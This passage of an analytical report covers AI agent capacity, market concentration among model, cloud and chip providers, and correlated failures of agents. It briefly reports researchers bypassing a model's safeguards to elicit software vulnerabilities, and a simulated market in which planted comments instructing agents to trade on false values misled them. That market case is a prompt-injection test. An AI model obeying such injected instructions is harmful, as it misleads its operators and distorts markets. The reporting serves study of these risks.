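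An agent's text grows with every tool result. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes another test based on real coding sessions, in which the median request had 88,000 tokens and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000. AA-AgentPerf's sessions are short by comparison, so 86 million is too high an estimate of how many agents could do long software jobs on those 1.5 million chips.

However, the bottom row of the table is probably too low. Epoch AI treated every request as a fresh text, but an agent's next request usually repeats the previous one with a little added at the end, so the machine can reuse the cache for the repeated part. This saves a lot of computation, because agents on OpenRouter use about five times as many tokens as humans and are mostly rereading (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Operators still have to store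 the cache between requests, and SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force them to move caches from the chip's own memory to slower memory.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on all the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027. They took the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, converted it into an equivalent number of GB300s, and multiplied by the number of agents each GB300 could run.

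Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the world's computing power could run about 1.9 billion concurrent agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 30 million to 170 million using the most capable models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the range was 30 million to 60 million. The same chips could therefore run at least 30 times as many DeepSeek agents as Fable agents.

If Li and Bye used NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 DeepSeek agents per chip, their supply of chips comes to about 33 million GB300s, each of which could run only one or two agents on Claude Fable 5. Anyone can inspect DeepSeek's parameters, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the Claude estimate is much less certain than the DeepSeek one.

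Li and Bye also converted agents into working hours. An agent running all week works 168 hours, about as many as four full-time employees. On that basis, the most capable agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Hours are a crude measure, since an agent may do an hour of human work in a minute, or spend a day failing at something a person finds easy.

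### Could the world run a billion agents?

IDC's forecast of a billion active agents by 2029 could be consistent with a capacity of 86 million running at once, because most agents would be idle most of the time, and an idle agent uses storage rather than computing power.

If an agent takes 217 actions a day, which is IDC's figure, and each action takes ten seconds, the agent is busy for 36 minutes, or 2.5% of the day. Of a billion such agents, only about 25 million would be running at once if their work were spread evenly around the clock. The ten seconds is an assumption, and the table shows how the number running at once changes with how busy the agents are.

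| What each of a billion agents does | Share of the day it is busy | Running at once | GB300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One one-minute response every eight days | 0.009% | 87,000 | 1,500 |
| 217 ten-second actions a day | 2.5% | 25 million | 440,000 |
| 217 one-minute actions a day | 15% | 150 million | 2.6 million |
| Works without pause | 100% | 1 billion | 17.4 million |

The top row roughly matches how often agents in Microsoft's own registry answered employees. A few data-centre halls could run a billion agents that answered that rarely. The ten-second agents would need less than a third of the GB300s sold by the end of 2025. Even if they all worked during the same eight hours, about 75 million would be running at once, and the full stock of those GB300s could just about support them.

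Running a billion agents nonstop would take more than eleven times as many GB300s as NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, and the chips alone would need about 16 gigawatts. All the world's AI hardware needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to the estimate in The Decoder's article.

All of these figures assume a model that needs as little computing power as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the billion agents used Claude Fable 5, even the 25 million running at once would need 40% to 85% of all the chips made from 2025 to 2027. If all billion agents worked the same eight hours, those chips wouldn't be enough. So the world can plausibly support a billion agents that do small jobs now and then on existing hardware, but it won't be able to run a billion agents nonstop on the best available models within the next year or two.

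### How fast capacity is growing

The number of agents that the world's chips can run is growing faster than the number of chips. Several growth rates are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| Tokens the world could produce, with the model and text length fixed | 3.4 times |
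| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |

The last figure comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. It is based on an index that *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced. The index covers memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic speed, because agents need all three. The figure is higher than the growth in computing power because newer chips have much better memory and links.

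The 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate could run about 200 million agents with 25,000-token texts at the end of 2025. Two years of growth at 3.4 times a year would raise that to 2.3 billion, reasonably close to the 1.9 billion that Li and Bye reached by a different method. With 128,000-token texts, the same growth would raise capacity from 17 million agents to about 190 million. Growth of 4.6 times a year would make both results nearly twice as high, but that rate comes from a single year that included a change of chip generation, so it is a poor basis for a long projection.

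Growth in sales of computing power has already slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since then. They also mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Memory is the most immediate constraint. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips can be built, and agents worsen the shortage because their long texts fill that memory. Downing describes this as a threat to an already undersupplied memory market. Better software can reduce the memory agents need. DeepSeek and Kimi models, for example, already compress their caches, which lets each chip serve far more agents.

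Power may matter more over a longer period. AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Li and Bye count chips when manufacturers ship them, but warn that delays in building data centres could postpone their use, and chips can't run agents until they have power. Replacing old chips with GB300s adds agents without adding power, because the GB300 can run more agents per megawatt, but each generation of old chips can only be replaced once.

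Larger models could cancel much of the growth in the number of agents. If capacity triples while operators move to models that need three times as much computing per agent, the number of agents running at once stays the same, though each would be more capable. Projecting the number of agents therefore requires guessing which models people will choose.

Falling prices, however, increase the number of agents an operator can run. Stewart cites Roodman and Emberson's finding that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. An operator satisfied with today's best agents may be able to run 13 times as many for the same money next year. So far, few operators have been satisfied with the same level of performance for a year, which is why the cost of the best agents has fallen much less than the cost of matching last year's best.

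### Will there be enough work for them?

In May 2026, researchers at Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power, but in October Li and Bye, also at Epoch, raised the possibility of a glut.

The case for a shortage is based on how many tokens people use. Google's traffic, and one estimate of all providers' traffic, had been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. Epoch AI estimated the level of demand from the heaviest users. Meta's employees used the equivalent of about 1 million output tokens each per day, and some Apple engineers had budgets that would buy 25 million a day from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. That is about 7 million to 130 million agents running at once, at 30 tokens a second each.

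By then the chips could probably produce around 10 billion tokens a second for requests of 25,000 tokens, given Epoch AI's growth rate. If demand kept growing three times as fast as supply, it would overtake that capacity between 2027 and 2029. For requests of 128,000 tokens, supply in May was already within the range of possible demand. But the top of that range is a high estimate, because these engineers were among the most intensive users in the world and their companies could easily afford it. The supply estimate also leaves out other chips, which make up about 60% of the world's AI computing power.

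A shortage of computing power would mainly raise prices. Epoch AI expects companies to reserve the largest models for work that justifies the cost, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced customers' usage limits at busy times.

The case for a glut is based on the gap between AI developers' projected revenue and what the chips could earn. The revenue of leading developers has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach around $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculated that the chips would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion if only a fifth of their capacity served paying customers at current prices. Spending would have to grow much faster than it has so far to keep even that fifth busy.

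The two views can be reconciled, because token use can grow tenfold while revenue grows fivefold if the average price per token halves. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to give agents work that wasn't worth paying for before. Prices will probably fall until customers use most of the chips, or companies will use the spare ones for training and research. OpenAI used more than half of its computing power for training and research in 2025. If companies worldwide used the same share, Li and Bye's estimate for the most capable models would fall from 30–170 million agents to about 13–75 million.

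## Who controls the agents now?

A few companies make most of the chips and models that agents depend on, while far more operators and users give agents their tasks. The available figures measure money for some of these groups and computing power or numbers of products for others, so the groups can be compared only roughly.

### Where the "80%" figure for model providers comes from

Over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents. It cites *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern et al., 2025), a report in which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together.

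The market here is US companies' spending on models they use through an API, which lets one company's software call another company's model. In November 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies and asked how they divided their work among models. It weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and checked the results against published financial figures where it could.

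The 88% is therefore an estimate of spending, not deployments. Tully and colleagues classed only 16% of the underlying deployments at large companies and 27% of those at start-ups as true agents, in which a model plans, acts and adapts to the results. The estimate also leaves out companies outside the United States, ChatGPT subscriptions, and whatever AI companies run for themselves.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it ranked first. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, ranked the same three companies differently, with OpenAI at 55.3%, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3% in September 2025, or about 76% together. Menlo and Langfuse probably looked at different kinds of customer. Both sets of figures support the claim that three providers have most of the market, but the "over 80%" figure and Anthropic's first place depend on Menlo's sample.

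### Measuring concentration with one number

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring the market shares gives large companies much more weight than small ones.

In Menlo's figures, the three leading providers contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 to the index. The remaining 12% of the market would add 144 if one company had all of it, and almost nothing if hundreds of companies shared it. The index is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about three and a half.

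The top three have a smaller combined share in Langfuse's figures, but the index is still at least 3,283 because OpenAI alone has more than half the market. A common failure, such as a bad update from the largest provider, would reach 40% of the market on Menlo's figures and 55% on Langfuse's.

The market for models that write software is probably even more concentrated. Anthropic had 54% of that market and OpenAI 21%, which gives a concentration index of at least 3,357. Writing software is the largest single use in Menlo's estimate of spending on AI applications.

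A leading provider can lose its position even when the index is high. According to Tully and colleagues, OpenAI had 50% of the enterprise market in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an index of at least 2,693. The market was about as concentrated then as in 2025, but over those two years OpenAI lost nearly half its share and Anthropic more than tripled its own. Customers evidently could leave a provider, though most who left went to another of the same three.

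The index treats every company as independent, so it misses cases in which several providers rent the same cloud.

### Clouds and chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use.

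The table combines those ownership data with Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power the leading developers used (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

| Developer | Computing power used at the end of 2025, in H100 chips | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
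| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

These are median estimates, and some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

The table lists Google as both a competitor of Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. On Menlo's figures, the two companies' models had 61% of the market, and a serious failure in Google's data centres could disrupt both. Anthropic might be able to move some of its work to Amazon, so 61% is the most of the market that such a failure could directly affect. The two companies' reliance on shared suppliers has grown since then, because SpaceX now rents computing power to both.

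The five developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, a little under 40% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimated were running worldwide at the time. Much of the rest ranked advertisements, recommended videos, or served cloud companies' other customers. A company that can't afford a data centre can therefore still run a large fleet of agents by renting chips, as long as one of a few owners is willing to rent to it.

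The chip layer is more concentrated than the provider layer. NVIDIA's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's supply most of the rest, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's share alone adds at least 3,600 to the index. But NVIDIA's power over agents is indirect, because it comes from deciding who gets the next chips. That affects how many agents a company can run next year, but refusing to sell more chips doesn't affect the agents running on those already delivered.

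### Which models do agent products run on?

The *AI Agent Index* is a better guide to agents than Menlo's survey, because it covers only products that meet a strict definition. In the Index, Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products depended on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The true number is probably closer to 25, because five of the products came from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers generally run their own models.

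The products come from many more companies than the models do. The AI Agent Index lists 30 products from 22 developers, including Salesforce, SAP, Opera and Zapier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made ten of them, so for a third of the list the model provider also wrote the harness. HubSpot, by contrast, sells an agent builder, Breeze, that supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically, so a business using it cannot choose the provider.

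The index describes products as they were on December 31, 2025. Each product counts once, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, so the index can't show what share of the world's agents run on GPT. It also excludes agents that only write code and agents that companies keep for internal use.

Tully and colleagues estimate that start-ups earned 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. Control over which products a company uses is also spreading within the company. About 27% of spending on AI applications began with individual employees trying a tool, compared with 7% for ordinary software. The 27% excludes tools that employees buy with their own credit cards, and in those cases the employer may not know that it has agents to control.

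Individual ownership can also be uneven. On Moltbook, for example, about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million registered agents. No survey yet measures how the world's agents are divided among their users.

### What concentrates control

Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and the cost keeps rising. The computing power used to train these models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Amazon and Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025. Few companies can raise that much money, and those that do can spread the cost over many customers. OpenAI, for example, has about a billion users.

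A provider with many customers can also learn more from them. If a million agents fail to fill in the same kind of form, the provider can see the pattern and, where its agreements with customers allow, train the next model to handle it. A new competitor has no such records. It is unclear how much this helps, partly because rivals can get some of the benefit without the customers. They can train their own models on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. US investigators have accused major Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through fake accounts, and rivals may have gained a good part of the leading providers' advantage this way.

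Buying an agent is more convenient than building one, and this concentrates control in the companies that sell them. Companies bought 76% of their AI tools ready-made in 2025, up from 53% in 2024, according to Tully and colleagues. Companies that buy agents from the same seller usually all accept that seller's harness, and often its choice of model.

### What spreads it

Falling prices help smaller providers, because a cheap model this year may be able to do a task that only the most expensive model could do last year, and many companies can supply cheap models. Operators who always want the best model still have to buy from the same few providers.

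Common protocols make it easier to leave a provider. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to tools such as a calendar or a database. A company that uses it can replace the model and keep its connections, which it might otherwise have to rewrite. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products supported MCP, including 12 of the 13 sold for business workflows. Only six supported Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies communicate.

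Open protocols remove only some of the obstacles to switching. Staufer and colleagues note that vendors often promote their own connectors over the open ones. Standing instructions written for one model may also work badly with another, so an operator has to retest its agents after switching.

Open-weight models go further, because an operator that runs its own copy needs no outside provider, and the original developer can't raise the price.

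### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded in November 2026 that companies of all sizes were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with the leading American systems. They also found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

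The committees examined three companies in detail: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. The models run on US-based companies' servers, and one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

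Airbnb is therefore both operator and provider for this assistant. It decides when to update the model and can switch it off, and Alibaba can do neither. Airbnb has more control over the agent, in the usual sense, than it would if it rented a model from OpenAI.

The committees argue that Chinese developers keep some influence because their priorities and assumptions shaped the model during training. This is fair, but that influence is fixed once a company downloads the model, so Alibaba can't use it to give Airbnb's assistant a new order. The practical difficulty is that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If someone then discovers a flaw in the original, many of the affected companies may not know they have it.

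A more ordinary worry is that users depend on the developer for the next version. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, Airbnb could keep using its current copy, but that copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

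It's hard to tell how common such arrangements are. In late 2025, Tully and colleagues put open-weight models at 11% of the US enterprise market, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese ones at 1%. A year later, the House committees described Chinese models as widely used. Use may have grown quickly, but the two sources also measured different things. An operator that downloads Qwen for free and runs it on its own servers may add little or nothing to a measure based on API spending. The committees concede that much of the use is hard to track, and they present their three companies as examples.

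They also had a policy to argue for. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, and an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. The bill of materials would be useful whatever one thinks of China, since companies can't manage a dependence they don't know about.

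There are signs of the same trend outside the United States. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), by a US government commission on relations with China, reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' parameters and charge much less than foreign competitors for their best products. By March 2026, the Chinese model family Qwen had become the largest on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Publishing parameters distributes control more reliably than it produces variety, because thousands of companies can each control their own copy of Qwen and still share its weaknesses.

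### The fleets that AI companies run for themselves

AI companies also run large numbers of agents themselves. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent running nonstop for about a century.

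OpenAI set the goal, deployed the agents and supplied the model, so it was the user, operator and provider at once. A single foolish instruction could have reached every agent. Microsoft has far more agents, over 500,000 internally, but its employees built many of them separately for unrelated jobs.

The Navier–Stokes fleet was small compared with what OpenAI could run. By the earlier estimate for GPT-5, the chips that served OpenAI's customers in 2025 could have had about 7 million agents writing at once. Even if each mathematics agent needed 50 times as much computing power, 10,000 of them would have used about 7% of those chips. OpenAI can also use its research chips, so it can run large fleets without interrupting service to customers.

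Few outsiders can stop such a fleet. The cloud companies that own the chips could cut it off, and a government with the legal power could order it shut down, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But they would first have to know that the fleet existed. Market surveys and the *AI Agent Index* leave out agents that a company runs for itself, so the public usually learns of them only when the company announces a result or something goes wrong.

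## What happens when agents that share a provider or a model fail together?

When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, every agent running on them stopped, whoever owned it. Agents that share a provider or a model can also fail together by making the same mistake while they keep working. Operators usually notice an outage within minutes, but a shared mistake can last for weeks before anyone finds the cause.

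### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The order banned access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

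Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening because it couldn't check users' nationality. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities.

It also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Customers could rent Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Having several clouds available didn't help them, because one provider controlled the model on all of them.

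In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned for everyone the next day. The public had been without Fable for more than 18 days, or about 440 hours.

The effect on customers was probably small. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, judged in *Total Recall* that substantial harm to large companies was unlikely, because the models were only days old and few companies had built anything important on them, but it gave no figures. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most operators could go back to the models they had used the week before.

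The same order would do more damage if it applied to a model that companies had relied on for a year. Forrester warned that a provider may be legally unable to give notice, and that a business can lose a model that it didn't know one of its software suppliers had built on. It recommended software that can send work to a different provider, with a tested fallback.

That would have worked in June, since the order named only one company's models, but it might not work next time. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if the finding is right, a government that applied one standard to every provider would have withdrawn several companies' models at once. Forrester thinks buying from a foreign provider doesn't solve the problem either, because the customer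 then depends on another government.

### Ordinary outages

Most outages are much shorter than the June withdrawal and have more ordinary causes. On March 4, 2026, a scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued jobs at once, which left too little capacity to run the models. OpenAI (2026) reported about 30 minutes of errors and delays across several models. In another incident, engineers made a configuration change that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. Logins failed, and OpenAI recorded errors in ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex.

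On November 23, requests to Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and several other Claude models failed more often than usual for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). In all three cases, an operator that switched to another model from the same provider could have encountered the same errors.

### What splitting a fleet achieves

If a provider is down 0.5% of the time, a fleet that depends on it stops for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

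The operator could instead split the fleet equally among four providers, each down 0.5% of the time. The average agent would still lose 44 hours a year. But if the providers fail independently, the chance that all four are down at a given moment is 0.005⁴, or one in 1.6 billion, so the whole fleet would stop for about a fiftieth of a second a year on average.

That result depends heavily on the providers failing independently. If 10% of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that hits all four at once, the whole fleet stops for 4.4 hours a year, 800,000 times as long as it would if the failures were independent.

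| Arrangement | Average agent stopped, per year | Exactly a quarter of the fleet stopped | Whole fleet stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours | Never | 44 hours |
| Four independent providers | 44 hours | 173 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| Four providers, 10% of downtime shared | 44 hours | 156 hours | 4.4 hours |

With four providers, the operator has to deal with an outage about four times as often. Whether this is worth it depends on how much more harm failures do when they happen together than when they are spread out. If the agents pay refunds, 10,000 late payments do roughly the same harm in one day as over a year, so splitting the fleet gains little. Splitting helps more if the agents book hospital appointments, because patients have nowhere else to go if all the agents fail at once.

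If, for example, damage grows with the square of the share of agents that have stopped, four independent providers would cut the yearly damage by about 75%. Four providers with 10% of their downtime in common would cut it by about 67%, so splitting the fleet is worthwhile even when the providers aren't fully independent.

An operator can also reduce the average loss by letting its agents switch providers during an outage, since an agent then stops only when every provider it can use is down. This requires spare capacity at the other providers. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic had 40% of the market in 2025, so if all its customers moved at once, traffic at the remaining providers would rise by two thirds.

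### Are providers independent?

On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, all had outages. Single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that the disruptions overlapped for 93 minutes (*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, 2026).

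The three services may have failed together for less time than that. OpenAI fixed a routing error after about 34 minutes and then recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

SpaceXAI blamed Grok's problems on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The Memphis outage may therefore explain Claude's problems too, although Anthropic referred only to an infrastructure issue.

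ChatGPT's problems are harder to explain this way. Some people suggested that users who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI attributed the problems to its own routing error. The large cloud companies reported no downtime, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

If each company were down 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, and it would take around 1,400 years to accumulate 93 minutes of overlap. But status pages also record partial disruptions, which are more common than full outages. If each service had some kind of disruption 2% of the time, 93 minutes would take only about 22 years, so the overlap could plausibly be a coincidence.

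The September 3 failures are therefore weak evidence about how often providers fail together, but better evidence about fallback plans. A business that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve appeared to have two providers, but both providers used machines from the same company, and both were failing that morning.

### Faults that don't stop the agents

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and investigated only when the complaints persisted into late August.

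One bug misrouted requests. In its worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). Another bug corrupted the text that some servers produced. A third came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and the bugs showed different symptoms on different platforms. The variety of chips probably kept some of the bugs from affecting every request. It also made the bugs harder to diagnose, because the reports didn't point to a single cause.

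An outage is easy for the operator to notice, but an agent that receives a slightly worse answer usually carries on. A shop might discover only weeks later that its agent has refunded the wrong customers. Using more agents on the same model doesn't make such mistakes cancel out, as a short piece of algebra shows.

### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose N agents each estimate the prices of the same used cars. Each agent's errors average zero and have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. Any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together, so their covariance is ρσ².

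The variance of the average estimate is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N²

The first term in the brackets contains one variance for each agent. The second contains one covariance for each ordered pair of agents, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. Rearranging gives:

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks towards zero as N grows, because unrelated errors cancel. The second part doesn't contain N. Adding agents increases the number of pairs almost as fast as the N² in the denominator, so the shared part of the error remains.

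If a single agent's typical error is $1,000, the typical error of the average is as follows:

| Correlation between agents | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $316 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | $436 | $330 | $316 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $742 | $711 | $707 |

If the correlation between agents is 0.1, ten thousand agents do no better than ten independent ones. In general, a very large group with correlation ρ does as well as 1/ρ independent agents.

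The formula matters most where agents' actions add up, as in a market, where everyone's orders move the same price. It leaves out any bias that all the models share, because variance only measures how errors vary around their mean. If every model overvalues cars by $500, the average will be $500 too high whatever the correlation.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers worried about algorithmic monoculture before AI agents became common. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than each person's alternative. They explained that decision-makers who share an algorithm also share its errors.

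Hiring shows how this can happen. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all ten will almost certainly get past at least one. Now suppose all ten switch to the same program, which wrongly rejects only 5%. Each employer makes half as many mistakes, but they all reject the same people, so one good applicant in 20 is rejected by all ten.

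Using different models may not avoid this problem, because they often seem to make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements of this from 2025. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that shared architectures drove much of the agreement. Goel and colleagues found that agreement increases as models become more capable.

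Ross and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested whether the same is true of agents that act. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the results.

They then used regression to separate each model's trades into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between price and value, and so pushes the price towards the value. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a habit of following trends. They calculated how closely the non-corrective parts moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

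More capable pairs were more strongly correlated, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning (t = 4.88) or with people's ratings in head-to-head comparisons (t = 3.94). Two models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than two from different providers. The variance of the non-corrective part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models couldn't bring it below 0.010. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.48, so a crowd of such models is worth only about two independent ones.

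Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the sample is closer to seven independent observations than to 21, and the reported statistical significance is probably too high.

The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven in the experiment were among these, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Kim and colleagues' much larger sample suggests the opposite, at least if models from one company tend to share an architecture.

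Calling the non-corrective part "error" can also mislead. The regression removed only the response to the price gap, so what remains includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions. Capable models may agree more partly because they all respond to the same useful information. As Ross and colleagues accept, non-corrective behaviour can be well reasoned, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.010 is harmful.

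Most of the models were also small, cheap ones, so the trend may not continue among the leading models of late 2026.

### The simulated market

Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market for a single share. The share's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. Some traders were AI agents that saw a rough signal of the true value. The rest were "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders bought more than they sold, and fell when they sold more.

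At first, the more AI agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with only AI agents, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, had the largest error because it traded the most cautiously. All the agents in a given market ran on the same model, so a monoculture did well here.

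The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal of the true value was 25–30% too high. Agents sold when they should have bought, and in markets with only AI agents, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini agents, 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet.

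The comparison makes the agents look a little worse than it should, because noise traders can't read the comments and so can't be misled by them. People who read eight unanimous warnings might also have sold, but the experiment included no people. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily agents follow instructions in the text they read.

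Each condition had only three runs, or five in the earlier test, in a market with one share. The researchers call it an open question whether the results hold in other domains.

The simulation can't show whether a mixture of models would have coped better, because no market contained one. The appendix offers a useful way to think about it, though. It divides the variance of each agent's non-corrective behaviour into a part that agents of the same model family share, a part that all agents share because they see the same information or start from the same position, and a part peculiar to each agent. With K equally common and independent families and a very large number of agents, the variance of the average is:

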